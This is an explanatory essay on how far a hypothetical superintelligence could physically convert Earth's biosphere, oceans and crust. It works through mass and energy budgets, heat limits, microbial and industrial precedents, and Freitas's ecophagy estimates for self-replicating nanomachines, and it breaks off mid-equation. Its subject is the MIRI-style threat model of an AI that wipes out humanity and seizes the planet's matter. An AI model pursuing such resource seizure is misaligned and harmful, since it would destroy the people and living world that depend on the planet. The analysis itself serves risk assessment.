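# How far a superintelligence could reshape the Earth's matter, and what would limit it

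## What the question assumes and the quantities it turns on

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans, and humanity collectively, at nearly all intellectual work, including science and engineering. No such system exists, but some writers on AI risk expect that one would physically remake the Earth's living matter, surface and oceans, and perhaps the whole planet. The best-known recent version of this view comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. A review in The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, sums up the book's possible endings, in which the system turns all organic matter on the planet into computing resources, boils the oceans dry by using them as coolant, or surrounds the Sun with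 collectors and leaves the Earth in darkness.

These claims are about mass, power and time, so anyone can check them against the planet's resources. The question assumes that the system has unconstrained physical reach, meaning that it can build and run any device that physical law and available resources allow. How much of the Earth's matter could it then rearrange, how fast, and what would stop it?

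### What the supposition grants

Yudkowsky and Soares make nearly the same supposition. They call the particular technologies speculative in their book's online supplement, under *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* They think it is easier to predict that a superintelligence's technology would run close to the physical limits than to predict which devices it would use. Another page, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, treats the time needed to invent such technology as a separate question.

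The supposition is that the superintelligence starts with finished designs, without years of research or failed prototypes. It would still need time, energy and raw material to build the machines, and whether anyone would fight back is left open. The supposition also sets aside an ongoing dispute over whether the smallest proposed machines can work at all.

Arguments about these scenarios often mix three questions: whether such a system will exist, whether it would want to use the Earth this way, and whether physics permits it. *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's summary of its case, treats the first as likely and argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have both the motive and the ability to wipe out humanity. A sceptical review of the book in Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, lists different open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals,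 whether an AI with the wrong ones would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system arrives. Neither treats the physics as a separate question. "Able to kill everyone" is a much weaker claim than "able to boil the oceans", because an engineered microbe could kill everyone while moving very little matter.

Opinion on the first question has ranged widely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiplied ten conditional probabilities to get a 0.4% chance of AI that does nearly all valuable work at the same cost as human workers by that year. MIRI's researchers would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. The 2023 estimate is now mostly of historical interest, and the arrival date does not affect how much heat a planet can radiate. On motive, a commenter under the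 essay *But why would the AI kill us?* guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, though industry growing at full speed could wreck the human habitat anyway.

The third question, what physics permits, is the main subject here, and answering it requires numbers. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments over whether AI could make economies grow about ten times faster. It finds that people who object on grounds of physical limits tend not to work out how much growth those limits would still allow. The same criticism applies to both sides of the debate over planetary conversion, because saying that physics allows or forbids it is uninformative without a figure in watts.

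### The planet's budgets

Living matter is the smallest of the stocks. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) combines hundreds of studies and estimates that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, uncertain by a factor of 1.7. Plants hold about 450 billion tonnes, much of it in wood. Carbon makes up roughly half of dry biomass, and *Unveiling patterns in human dominated landscapes*, a study of the mass of built structures in the United States, uses a factor of 2.0 to convert carbon to dry mass. With that factor, the dry mass of everything alive is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg.

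Simple physics gives most of the other masses. Air pressure at the surface is the weight of the air above it, so the mass of the atmosphere is pressure times area, divided by the acceleration of gravity. The mass of the oceans can be estimated from their area, 71% of the surface, and their average depth of about 3.7 km. Newton's law of gravitation gives the mass of the whole Earth from its surface gravity and radius. The crust's mass is the least exact, because its thickness ranges from about 7 km under the oceans to several tens of kilometres under the continents.

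Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, gives the power of sunlight reaching the Earth as 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. This is the power the Earth's disc intercepts at the top of the atmosphere, although he describes it as the power received at the surface. The planet reflects about 30% of it and absorbs the rest. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, take human energy use in 2022 as 1.8 × 10⁵ terawatt-hours, an average of 2 × 10¹³ watts.

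Geothermal flow is the heat that leaks out of Earth's interior. Freitas uses 0.05 watts per square metre, and Balbi and Lingam give 0.074 for radioactivity alone. The usual geophysical estimate for the total, which also includes heat left over from the planet's formation, is about 0.09.

| Quantity | Total | Per square metre of the Earth's surface | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living biosphere, dry | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg | 2 kg | Bar-On and colleagues, carbon doubled |
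| Atmosphere | 5 × 10¹⁸ kg | 10 tonnes | surface pressure |
| Oceans | 1.4 × 10²¹ kg | 2,700 tonnes | area and mean depth |
| Crust | roughly 3 × 10²² kg | 60,000 tonnes | thickness and density |
| Whole Earth | 6 × 10²⁴ kg | 12 million tonnes | surface gravity and radius |
| Sunlight intercepted | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 340 W | Freitas |
| Sunlight absorbed | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W | 240 W | 70% of the line above |
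| Human power use, 2022 | 2 × 10¹³ W | 0.04 W | Balbi and Lingam |
| Geothermal flow | 4.7 × 10¹³ W | 0.09 W | standard geophysical value |

Spread evenly over the globe, all living things would have a mass of about two kilograms per square metre, compared with ten tonnes for the air above. Converting the planet would involve about five billion times as much mass as converting the biosphere, although popular accounts tend to mention the two together.

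Sunlight is by far the largest of the energy flows. Human industry already uses energy at nearly half the rate that heat flows out of the Earth's interior, so geothermal energy could not support much growth even if machines captured all of it. The sunlight the planet absorbs is almost 6,000 times present human energy use. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold, which would require half of all absorbed sunlight.

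### Why so few doublings suffice

A stock of machines that builds more machines grows the way a bacterial colony does: it becomes twice as large in each doubling time. The number of doublings between a starting amount and a final amount is

n = log₂(final ÷ initial)

The number n is how many times the first amount must double to reach the second. Ten doublings multiply a stock by 1,024, so a thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, a millionfold increase twenty and a billionfold increase thirty. One kilogram of self-replicating machinery (machinery that copies itself using the materials and energy around it) would match the dry mass of the biosphere after 50 doublings. It would match the mass of the atmosphere after 62, the oceans after 70, the crust after 75 and the whole Earth after 82.

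MIRI lists underestimating exponential growth among the common errors in this debate, and points to the "counter-intuitively small number of doublings" that a takeover by replicating machines or organisms would need. The arithmetic is correct, but the count changes so little between modest and enormous claims that it doesn't help a reader judge which to believe. Starting with a tonne instead of a kilogram saves ten doublings, and converting the entire planet instead of all living things adds only 32.

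The elapsed time depends mainly on the doubling time. Fifty doublings take 50 days at one a day and 50 years at one a year. The formula gives the elapsed time only if the doubling time stays constant, and no growing population can keep it constant forever. The last doubling uses as much material as all the earlier ones together, so a shortage that nobody notices at one thousandth of the final size can stop growth ten doublings later.

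Human power use would have to double about 12.5 times to equal all the sunlight Earth absorbs. At 1% growth a year, each doubling takes about 70 years, so reaching that level would take roughly 870 years. This fits the main result of Balbi and Lingam, who find that an Earth-like planet loses habitable conditions within about 1,000 years of such growth. If power use doubled every year, it would reach that level in about 12.5 years.

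### How a planet sheds heat

Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat, and a planet surrounded by vacuum can lose significant heat only by radiating it. Under the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a surface radiates at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. A steady flow of added heat therefore warms the planet until its outgoing radiation has risen by the same amount, so more added power means a higher steady temperature.

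Balbi and Lingam write the balance, per square metre of the Earth's surface, as

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

- S is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, about 1,360 watts per square metre. The 4 is there because a sphere has four times the area of the disc that catches the light.
- A is the albedo, the fraction of sunlight reflected, about 0.3.
- Q is the added heat from technology, in watts per square metre.
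- τ (tau) is the effective share of the surface's radiation that gets out through the atmosphere. For today's Earth it comes to about 0.6, and a stronger greenhouse effect lowers it.
- σ (sigma) is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power.
- T is the average surface temperature in kelvin, now about 288 (15 °C).

Dividing the balance with added heat by the balance without it removes both τ and σ:

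T = T₀ × (1 + P/P☉)^¼

Here T₀ is the temperature before the addition, P the total added power and P☉ the absorbed sunlight, 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts.

| Added power | Share of absorbed sunlight | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹³ W (human use now) | 0.02% | 0.01 °C |
| 10¹⁵ W | 0.8% | 0.6 °C |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁶ W | 10% | 7 °C |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W | 100% | 54 °C |

The lower rows probably understate the warming, since the formula holds A and τ fixed. Warmer air carries more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice leaves a darker surface. The formula does reasonably well for small additions of heat. Balbi and Lingam tested it on the waste heat that Flanner, in climate simulations of 2009, had projected for the United States and western Europe in 2100. They got between 0.36 and 1.8 °C of warming, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 °C in the simulations.

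How much a given amount of power warms the planet depends on its source. Fission, fusion, fossil fuel and sunlight beamed down from space all add heat that the surface would not otherwise have received. A solar panel on the ground mostly diverts energy that would have become heat there anyway, so it warms the planet only to the extent that it is darker than what it covers. Even a perfectly black Earth, with A at zero, would settle about 27 °C warmer by this formula. That would be disastrous for living things, but it is half the warming that would result if reactors added as much power as Earth now absorbs from the Sun.

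A system with unconstrained reach could alter the planet's heat balance so that machines could release more power. Freitas worked out two extreme cases, both holding the surface at its present temperature. With no atmosphere, machines could release about 2 × 10¹⁶ watts. With no atmosphere and a perfect mirror keeping out the sunlight, they could release about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, which is everything that a surface at 288 kelvin radiates. He dismissed such engineering because it would devastate the living world, but a system indifferent to life would not share that objection. Even the mirrored planet, however, could shed less than twice the power it now absorbs from the Sun. Letting the planet get hot would raise the limit much further. At twice today's absolute temperature, around 300 °C, it would radiate sixteen times as much. Heat is thus a much tighter limit for organisms than for machines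 that can work at such temperatures.

The formula gives the temperature at which the planet settles, but not how long it takes to get there. Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, thermodynamics and the Earth's finite heat capacity will become its ultimate limit. Heat capacity alone only delays warming. Even if the added power equaled all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, it would take about a year and a half to warm the oceans by one degree throughout their depth, though land and surface water would warm much sooner.

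The boldest timing in MIRI's *The Problem* is that self-replicating machinery could easily make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months through waste products and heat. MIRI gives no doubling time, but we can estimate the one required for heat. If the threshold is waste heat equal to 10% of absorbed sunlight, which would eventually warm the Earth by 7 °C or more, machines that started with all of today's human power supply would need about nine doublings to reach it. To do that in three months, they would have to double every ten days. If they started with a single one-gigawatt power station, they would need 23 or 24 doublings, or one every four days. Poisonous by-products might make the Earth uninhabitable at much lower power. But heat could do so within a few months only if an entire industrial base, including its power supply, can copy itself in days.

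### The limits that the cases test

Energy is the first limit in most of the scenarios, since machines take energy both to build and to run. The supply of particular elements is a separate limit, because a design that calls for a kilogram of carbon cannot use a kilogram of rock instead, and the biosphere contains relatively little carbon. Replication speed sets the doubling time, and the need to shed heat limits how much power can be used at a given temperature. Gravity hardly affects a machine that digests a forest, but it becomes the main limit if the plan is to move the planet's matter into space, because each kilogram must be lifted against the gravity of the rest.

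Opposition from people or rival AI systems has no unit of measurement, so it is not in the table. Its effectiveness depends heavily on when it begins. Ten doublings before the machines stop multiplying, a defender faces about a thousandth of their final number. Twenty doublings before, it is about a millionth, but the machines may not have been noticed by then.

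## How microbes and human industry have already changed the planet

Microbes and human industry have each changed the whole planet by growing. Cyanobacteria, single-celled organisms that live on sunlight, put oxygen into an atmosphere that had almost none. Human industry has accumulated concrete, gravel, brick and metal that together weigh about as much as all living things. Both started small and grew by doubling, so they are evidence of how far such growth can go and what slows it down.

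### How cyanobacteria put oxygen into the air

Photosynthesis uses sunlight to build organic matter from carbon dioxide, and it needs a supply of electrons. The earliest photosynthetic microbes probably took them from hydrogen gas, and later ones from dissolved iron. The ancestors of today's cyanobacteria evolved a way to take them from water, which is far more plentiful. In outline, the reaction is

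CO₂ + H₂O + light → CH₂O + O₂

where CH₂O stands for organic matter and the oxygen is a waste product. Breathing and decay run the reaction backwards and use the oxygen up again. Oxygen therefore builds up only if some of the organic matter escapes decay, for example by settling into mud that later turns to rock.

Geologists date the rise of oxygen in the air, known as the Great Oxidation, mainly from sulfur in rocks. In air without oxygen, ultraviolet light produces an unusual mix of sulfur isotopes, and that mix disappears from the rocks for good once oxygen rises. *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation* (Horne, Goldblatt and Kump, 2025) puts the event at 2.4 billion years ago, while *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event* dates its start to between 2.32 and 2.22 billion years ago. Oxygen rose from about one part per million or less to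 probably 1% of the air, according to *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*. Most of today's 21% came more than a billion years later.

Oxygen now makes up 23% of the atmosphere's mass, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kg, roughly a thousand times the dry mass of everything alive. Cells changed far more matter than they contain because they processed it instead of turning it into more cells. Photosynthesis today captures about 100 billion tonnes of carbon a year and releases about 270 billion tonnes of oxygen. At that rate, it would produce all the oxygen in the air in only 4,500 years if none were used up.

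The physicist Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that something like "grey goo", self-replicating machines that consume the living world, has happened at least twice, with the origin of life and with the Great Oxidation. The comparison is fair in scale and harm. Garcia-Pichel, Lombard and colleagues (2019), in *Timing the Evolutionary Advent of Cyanobacteria and the Later Great Oxidation Event*, point out that oxygen is toxic to all life, and it may also have helped to freeze the planet by destroying methane, a greenhouse gas. But the cyanobacteria that produced the oxygen did not convert other organisms into copies of themselves, and the change was extremely slow.

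### Why it took hundreds of millions of years

Chemical traces in rocks suggest that oxygen-producing cells appeared up to 600 million years before the Great Oxidation. Some genetic estimates put the gap at more than a billion years. Many cyanobacteria can double in a day or less, so slow reproduction cannot explain the delay.

Part of the explanation is that volcanic gases, iron dissolved in the sea and methane in the air reacted with the oxygen and used it up. *Mantle data imply a decline of oxidizable volcanic gases* attributes the eventual rise of oxygen to a fall in the supply of these volcanic gases. Methane made the rise abrupt. While oxygen was scarce, there was no ozone layer, and ultraviolet light drove reactions in which methane and oxygen rapidly destroyed each other. Once there was enough oxygen for ozone to form, the ozone blocked the ultraviolet light. In the model Horne and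 colleagues use, an oxygen molecule then lasted about a thousand times longer, so the oxygen level jumped.

They also used the model, which tracks carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and phosphorus over the Earth's history, to find out what had kept oxygen production too low for so long. They started photosynthesis at various dates between 3.75 and 2.5 billion years ago, and the earlier it began, the longer oxygen took to build up in the air. The limit was phosphorus, which every cell needs and which reaches the sea mainly as the continents weather. Early cells took up the little there was and, when they died, carried it down into deep water without oxygen, where some of it ended up in sediment. If photosynthesis began after the surface had more than about 20% of its present phosphorus, oxygen filled the air almost at once in geological terms. Nitrogen could also be a limit. In runs where no microbe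 evolved a way to use nitrogen gas, the air stayed without oxygen until about 750 million years ago.

This is only one model, and it leaves out phosphorus from the seafloor and hot springs. Some geologists think the ancient ocean had about as much phosphate as today's. Oxygen also interferes with the enzyme that captures nitrogen, so the oxygen cyanobacteria released may have limited their growth. *Cyanobacterial Diazotrophy and Earth's Delayed Oxygenation* examines this possibility.

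Whichever explanation is right, the cells' doubling time had almost nothing to do with how long the planet took to change. Splitting water freed the cells from the shortage of hydrogen and iron, but according to Horne they then ran short of phosphorus. A designed replicator could also escape one shortage and run into another. But a superintelligence could mine phosphorus instead of waiting for rain to wash it out of rock, so the delay is poor evidence for how long a superintelligence would need to change the planet.

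### What stops a bacterium from outweighing the biosphere

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* can double every 20 minutes in a warm, rich broth. One cell weighs about 10⁻¹² grams. All living things together, including their water, weigh about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ grams, according to Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*. The number of doublings from one cell to that mass is

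log₂(2.2 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 10⁻¹²) ≈ 101

At three doublings an hour, this takes about 34 hours. The ecologist Pianka calculates in *Exponential Population Growth* that two hours later bacteria would cover the land and oceans one foot deep. After 44 hours they would outweigh the Earth. The microbiology chapter *Extremely small but incredibly active* extends the calculation to 48 hours and gets nearly 1,000 Earth masses, but it rounds loosely, and the same inputs give more than 3,000.

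Bacteria can't keep doubling every 20 minutes, because they run out of nutrients within hours. Deep seawater contains about 70 micrograms of dissolved phosphorus per litre, and each cell needs roughly 10⁻¹⁴ grams, so a litre has enough for about seven billion cells. The descendants of a single bacterium would use it up after 33 doublings, or 11 hours, even if everything else they needed were plentiful. Surface water usually has much less phosphorus.

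The cells would also run out of energy. Dry organic matter stores about 20 million joules per kilogram, and bacteria are about 70% water. In the last 20 minutes before they matched the biosphere's mass, the cells would have to store energy at about 5 × 10¹⁸ watts, more than 40 times the rate at which the Earth absorbs energy from sunlight. Cells that eat existing organic matter don't depend on the current supply of sunlight, but they can't store more energy than their food contains.

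Growth also releases heat, around 10 million joules for each kilogram of dry cells. In a packed mass of bacteria with no cooling, a single doubling would release enough heat to raise the temperature by more than 300 °C, though the cells would die long before that. In a milder version of this effect, microbes can heat the middle of a compost heap to 60 or 70 °C.

Crowding slows growth even when food is nearby. Cells in the middle of a thick colony get little food or oxygen and sit in their own waste, so most of the growth happens near the edge. The colony then spreads at a roughly steady speed instead of doubling at regular intervals. To reach the far side of the Earth in 34 hours, descendants of the first cell would have to travel at almost 600 kilometres an hour.

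Microscopic grazers and viruses kill many of the bacteria that do find food. Viruses alone kill roughly a fifth of the bacteria in the sea each day. As a species becomes more abundant, it also provides more food for anything that can digest it. Machines made of indigestible materials would escape this check unless someone built other machines to attack them. They would still need raw material, energy, cooling and room to spread.

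### Human industry and its trillion tonnes

Elhacham and colleagues estimated when human-made objects would outweigh living things. They counted solid objects still in use, such as buildings, roads, machines and plastics. They took these figures from existing yearly accounts of material use, which add what goes into new structures and subtract what people demolish or throw away. For living things, they combined forest inventories, satellite data and 15 vegetation models with an earlier census of other organisms.

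"Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass" estimates that the mass of human-made things overtook the dry mass of all living things in 2020, give or take six years, at about 1.1 trillion tonnes. In 1900 human-made mass was about 35 billion tonnes, or 3% of living mass. It has recently doubled about every 20 years, and at the time of the study people were adding 30 billion tonnes a year. Concrete and gravel make up most human-made mass. Plastic, at 8 billion tonnes including waste, weighs twice as much as all animals.

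The date of the crossing depends on what is counted. Including demolished and discarded material makes it earlier, in 2013, while including the water in living things instead makes it later, in 2037. Elhacham and colleagues also had to extrapolate human-made mass after 2015.

Later work broadly supports the total. Galbraith, Al Faisal and colleagues (2025), in *Delineating the technosphere*, also estimate about a trillion tonnes and a 20-year doubling time, but they rely partly on the same material accounts, so their estimate is not an independent check. Haberl, Baumgart and colleagues (2025), in *Weighing the global built environment*, used a different method for buildings, measuring their volume from satellite data and multiplying it by the typical mass of material per cubic metre. They got 547 billion tonnes (range 391 to 672 billion), about half the usual total.

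The six-year margin of error still looks too narrow. Streeck, Baumgart and colleagues (2025) compared 32 studies in *Quantifying material stocks in long-lived products*. The highest global estimate for a given kind of structure or product was typically 2.1 times the lowest, and for non-residential buildings it was seven times the lowest. Estimates for cement and some other single materials agree more closely, so the total may be more reliable than its parts. But because the total doubles every 20 years, a twofold error in it would move the crossing by 20 years.

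Nearly all the material in this human-made stock came from rock, sand and gravel rather than from living matter. Machines and vehicles, which move things and produce more of the stock, make up less than 2% of it.

Galbraith and colleagues find that the growth since 1900 fits a self-reinforcing process, in which existing roads, mines and factories help build more. In that sense the human economy is already a self-replicating system, although it needs people to run it. An industry without human workers might double much faster. Human-made mass would need almost 25 more doublings, or about 500 years at the present rate, to equal the mass of the Earth's crust.

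### Earth moved, land converted and carbon dioxide added

Industry moves far more material than it keeps. Galbraith and colleagues cite an estimate that machines move about 320 billion tonnes of rock and soil a year, roughly ten times as much as rivers, glaciers and other natural processes do. At this rate, machines move a mass equal to the dry mass of all life in three and a half years, but would take almost 100 million years to move a mass equal to the crust.

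Farming has directly affected living matter more than construction has. Cropland and pasture cover about 48 million square kilometres, a little over a third of the land. Elhacham and colleagues estimate that humanity has halved the mass of plants since farming began, from about two trillion tonnes to one. This is the closest precedent for a population consuming the biosphere, and it took thousands of years. Most of the lost plant matter did not become people or crops, since all domesticated crops together weigh only about 10 billion tonnes.

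Industry has changed the air much faster than photosynthesis did. Burning fossil fuels recombines buried carbon with oxygen, undoing a small part of what photosynthesis did over hundreds of millions of years. Carbon dioxide has risen from about 280 parts per million before industrialisation to more than 420, which adds about 1.1 trillion tonnes of the gas. That is about the dry mass of all life, but only 0.02% of the mass of the atmosphere. The added gas traps about two watts per square metre, some 50 times the heat that human energy use releases directly.

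Industry changed the climate without rebuilding much of the planet, and it took only about ten of its own doubling times, while cyanobacteria needed billions of theirs to change the air. People had concentrated fuel to burn, and they could carry fertiliser and water to places where plants lacked them. The human record is therefore better evidence of what a directed system could do, but industry's shortest doubling times were decades long, and the record includes no industry that copies itself in days.

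### Whether evolution would already have produced a planet-eater

Some people doubt that an all-consuming replicator is possible, because evolution hasn't produced one. Microbes have had more than three billion years to evolve one, with an enormous number of cells competing for food in every generation. A cell that could digest everything and outgrow every rival would leave the most descendants. On this view, the survival of forests and other microbes is evidence that no such design can work.

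The usual reply is that evolution can reach a design only through small changes that each produce an organism able to survive and reproduce. A cell that made silicon solar panels would need to purify silicon, which normally requires temperatures above 1,000 °C. A partly built furnace wouldn't help the cell, and the heat from a working one would kill it. Engineers can finish building a furnace before it has to be useful.

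The history of oxygen suggests that a method can be possible even if evolution has not yet found it. Life existed for hundreds of millions of years before any cell could split water, the reaction that releases oxygen. Today, plastic contains plenty of energy, but microbes have so far made little use of it.

Life also leaves most of the available sunlight unused. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) estimate that the biosphere captures around 5% of it for metabolism. That figure must include more than the energy stored in new growth, because 100 billion tonnes of carbon a year stores only about 0.1% of absorbed sunlight. They attribute the limit to the uneven supply of fresh water, phosphorus and nitrogen, and argue that an intelligent species can overcome such shortages by using energy to move materials.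 Irrigation and fertiliser already do this on a small scale. They also claim that a spacefaring species would face no practical resource limit except energy, but this claim concerns very long periods. Over days or months, the time needed to dig up and transport a scarce element would still slow growth.

The objection is strongest against replicators that resemble bacteria in their chemistry and food. Evolution has tested many such designs, and a new one would face the same shortages and many of the same predators. The objection is much weaker against machines made of materials that cells cannot produce. That removes one reason to think such machines are impossible, but does not show that they can be built. Commercial solar panels convert more than 20% of the light that hits them, while most crops store about 1%, but the panels are made in factories and cannot copy themselves.

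## Machines that would convert living matter into copies of themselves

The best-known warning that tiny machines could consume the living world came from the American engineer Eric Drexler. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he proposed the molecular assembler, a device that builds products by placing molecules in chosen positions. An assembler that can build another assembler is a self-replicating machine. Drexler worried that artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s could crowd out real plants and replace them with inedible foliage. He also worried that artificial bacteria that eat everything "could spread like blowing pollen, replicate swiftly, and reduce the biosphere to dust", possibly within days. Nanotechnologists came to call this threat the grey goo problem.

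Drexler's estimate of the speed, quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, is for a machine of a billion atoms, including a small computer, that places a million atoms a second. It would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium in good conditions. One machine working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours, but if the copies also built copies, there would be 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, with a total weight of only about a milligram. However, Drexler's machine floats in a bottle of suitable chemicals, and one loose in a forest would have to make those chemicals out of wood.

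Drexler later thought the fear had gone too far. In 2004 the Foresight Institute, which he founded, issued a press release titled *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*, announcing a paper on safe manufacturing that he had written with Chris Phoenix. It addressed the worry that machines would get out of control. A superintelligence that built such machines on purpose would be a different case, and this section assumes that it can build them.

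Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, made the first systematic attempt to work out how fast such machines could spread. Ecophagy is his word for converting the biosphere into self-replicating machines. He started from the speed that replication alone would allow, then added the limits one at a time.

### Why living matter and not rock

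Most classical designs for molecular machines are diamondoid, meaning made of stiff, diamond-like, covalently bonded material, and require a lot of carbon. Living tissue is about 23% carbon by weight, including its water, while crustal rock contains about 0.03%.

Rock is also a very poor source of energy. Freitas puts the power from natural radioactivity in crustal rock at about 10⁻⁷ watts per cubic metre, and his designs need between 10⁵ and 10⁹. The usual figure for continental crust is closer to 10⁻⁶, but even that is too low by a factor of at least a hundred billion. Most rock has already reacted with oxygen, so machines can't burn it either.

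Plants are fuel as well as building material. Freitas assumes 10 kg of living matter per square metre of land and about 10 million joules of recoverable energy per kilogram, which gives 100 million joules per square metre. Sunlight delivers at most a tenth of that in an eight-hour day. Burning all living matter would use up only about 0.5% of the oxygen in the air, so there is plenty of oxygen to burn it with.

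These machines would consume mostly wood. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that stems and tree trunks make up about 70% of plant mass, and that living things on land contain about 470 billion tonnes of carbon, compared with 6 billion in the sea. Animals contain only 2 billion. A machine that could digest only wood and leaves would therefore have access to most of the biosphere, which makes the design problem somewhat easier than Drexler's omnivorous bacterium suggests.

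Freitas thought the highest near-term risk might come from an even simpler machine, one that consumes a single uniform, energy-rich material and travels on it. His example is asphalt and tyre rubber, because vehicles would carry the machines from road to road. He estimated the world's road asphalt at 3 × 10¹³ kg, which is about 3% of the dry mass of all living things. Machines that consumed only roads would therefore severely damage transport but convert far less matter than the biosphere contains.

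### From one machine to the biosphere in two hours

Freitas's smallest plausible machine has two of Drexler's molecular arms and a simple computer. It contains about 70 million atoms and has a mass of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. Each arm makes about a million placements a second, so he takes 100 seconds as the minimum time for a copy. Arms moving a hundred times faster might cut this to about one second, but they would produce far more heat and make more mistakes, and he thinks that speed is probably unachievable.

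He describes the growth as

M(t) = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the starting mass, M(t) is the mass after t seconds and τ is the replication time. Solving for the time gives

t = τ × ln(M ÷ M₀)

For the final mass, Freitas assumes that living things contain 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg of carbon and have a total mass of about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg. If the machines are essentially all carbon, they can reach 23% of that total, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg. The time from a single machine is then

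t = 100 × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 100 × 75.6 ≈ 7,600 seconds

which is a little over two hours. The formula has e in it instead of 2 because Freitas assumes that each new part starts working as soon as it is finished, so that the stock grows by a factor of 2.7 every 100 seconds. If only complete machines can work, the stock doubles every 100 seconds and needs 109 doublings, or about three hours. With Drexler's copying time of 1,000 seconds, either answer becomes ten times longer.

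Freitas thought ecophagy would take longer than two hours. Building half of the final mass in the last 100 seconds, at his usual 100 million joules (100 MJ) per kilogram, would release about 6 × 10²⁰ watts. That is 5,000 times the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and a planet radiating that much would settle at over 2,000 °C. Each machine would also have to run at about 2 × 10⁹ watts per cubic metre to copy itself in 100 seconds at this energy cost, which is twice the top of the range Freitas gives for molecular machines.

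### Getting everywhere

The formula assumes that every machine always has food next to it. Machines released at one place would soon eat everything nearby and have to travel. Freitas estimates the least time they need to spread as

t = √(4πR² ÷ N) ÷ v

where R is the radius of the Earth, N is the number of places where the machines start and v is their speed. The square root is roughly the width of the patch that each starting group has to cover. A machine smaller than a dust grain can't fly fast under its own power, so Freitas sets v at 10 metres per second, about the average wind speed.

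From one site, the machines would need about 30 days to spread across the Earth. With 10,000 sites the time falls to six hours, and with a million sites, about 20 km apart, to 40 minutes. Freitas concludes that, given enough sites, dispersal does not by itself rule out conversion within about 1,000 seconds. This is correct, but something must first carry the machines to all those sites. He suggests aircraft, so conversion this fast would need a worldwide delivery system as well as the machines.

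Wind also reaches only what is above ground. About 40% of living carbon lies below the surface, according to Bar-On and colleagues, most of it in plant roots. Machines could follow the roots down from the trunk. The microbes in deep aquifers and beneath the seafloor, which hold about 15% of living carbon, would be much harder to reach. Freitas mentions field tests in which engineers injected pollution-eating bacteria into the ground and had trouble getting them to move, because the cells stuck to iron oxides in the soil. "The whole biosphere" in these calculations should probably mean the 85% near the surface.

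### Finding enough sulphur

These machines would need elements other than carbon. Freitas examined the composition of three molecular devices that other engineers had designed (a motion controller, a gas pump and a gear). For each element, he divided the amount the device needs by the amount in the human body or crustal rock, whichever contains more. The result is the factor by which a shortage of that element could slow replication.

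| Element | Share of device by weight | Richer source | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 20–58% | living matter, 23% | up to 3 times |
| Silicon | 4–53% | rock, 28% | up to 2 times |
| Phosphorus | 0–9% | living matter, 0.7% | up to 13 times |
| Nitrogen | 4–25% | living matter, 1.3% | 3 to 19 times |
| Fluorine | 0–0.8% | rock, 0.03% | up to 26 times |
| Sulphur | 4–8% | living matter, 0.2% | 19 to 41 times |

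Sulphur is the worst case. With a slowdown of 41, the two-hour conversion would take about three and a half days.

While food is plentiful, the shortage only delays replication, because a machine that needs 41 times as much sulphur as its food contains can process 41 kg of food for every kilogram it builds. In the last few doublings, less than 41 kg of food remains for each new kilogram of machine, and the shortage limits the total that can be built. By Freitas's figures, all living matter contains about 10¹³ kg of sulphur, enough for between a tenth and a quarter of the machines that the carbon would allow. The rest of the sulphur would have to come from soil, rock or seawater. Using the human body to represent the biosphere also understates the shortage, because wood contains much less nitrogen and sulphur than flesh.

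None of this rules out ecophagy, because the three devices were never meant to replicate and a designer could build a replicator from other materials. Freitas thinks careful design could largely avoid the shortages of phosphorus, nitrogen and fluorine. One of the three devices is already 91% carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and he accepts that a replicator made almost entirely of those four elements is at least theoretically possible. An able enough designer could therefore get around most of the element limit.

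### The heat limit

Freitas considers heat a tighter limit on the speed of conversion. If the machines heated the planet too much, they would destroy the living matter they need as raw material. Water boils at 373 kelvin (100 °C) at normal pressure, and wood can catch fire at about 500 kelvin.

He looks at the last replication cycle, in which the machines double for the final time. The planet must then radiate the heat from the machines as well as the heat from the Sun:

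E ÷ t + P = 4πR² × ε × σ × T⁴

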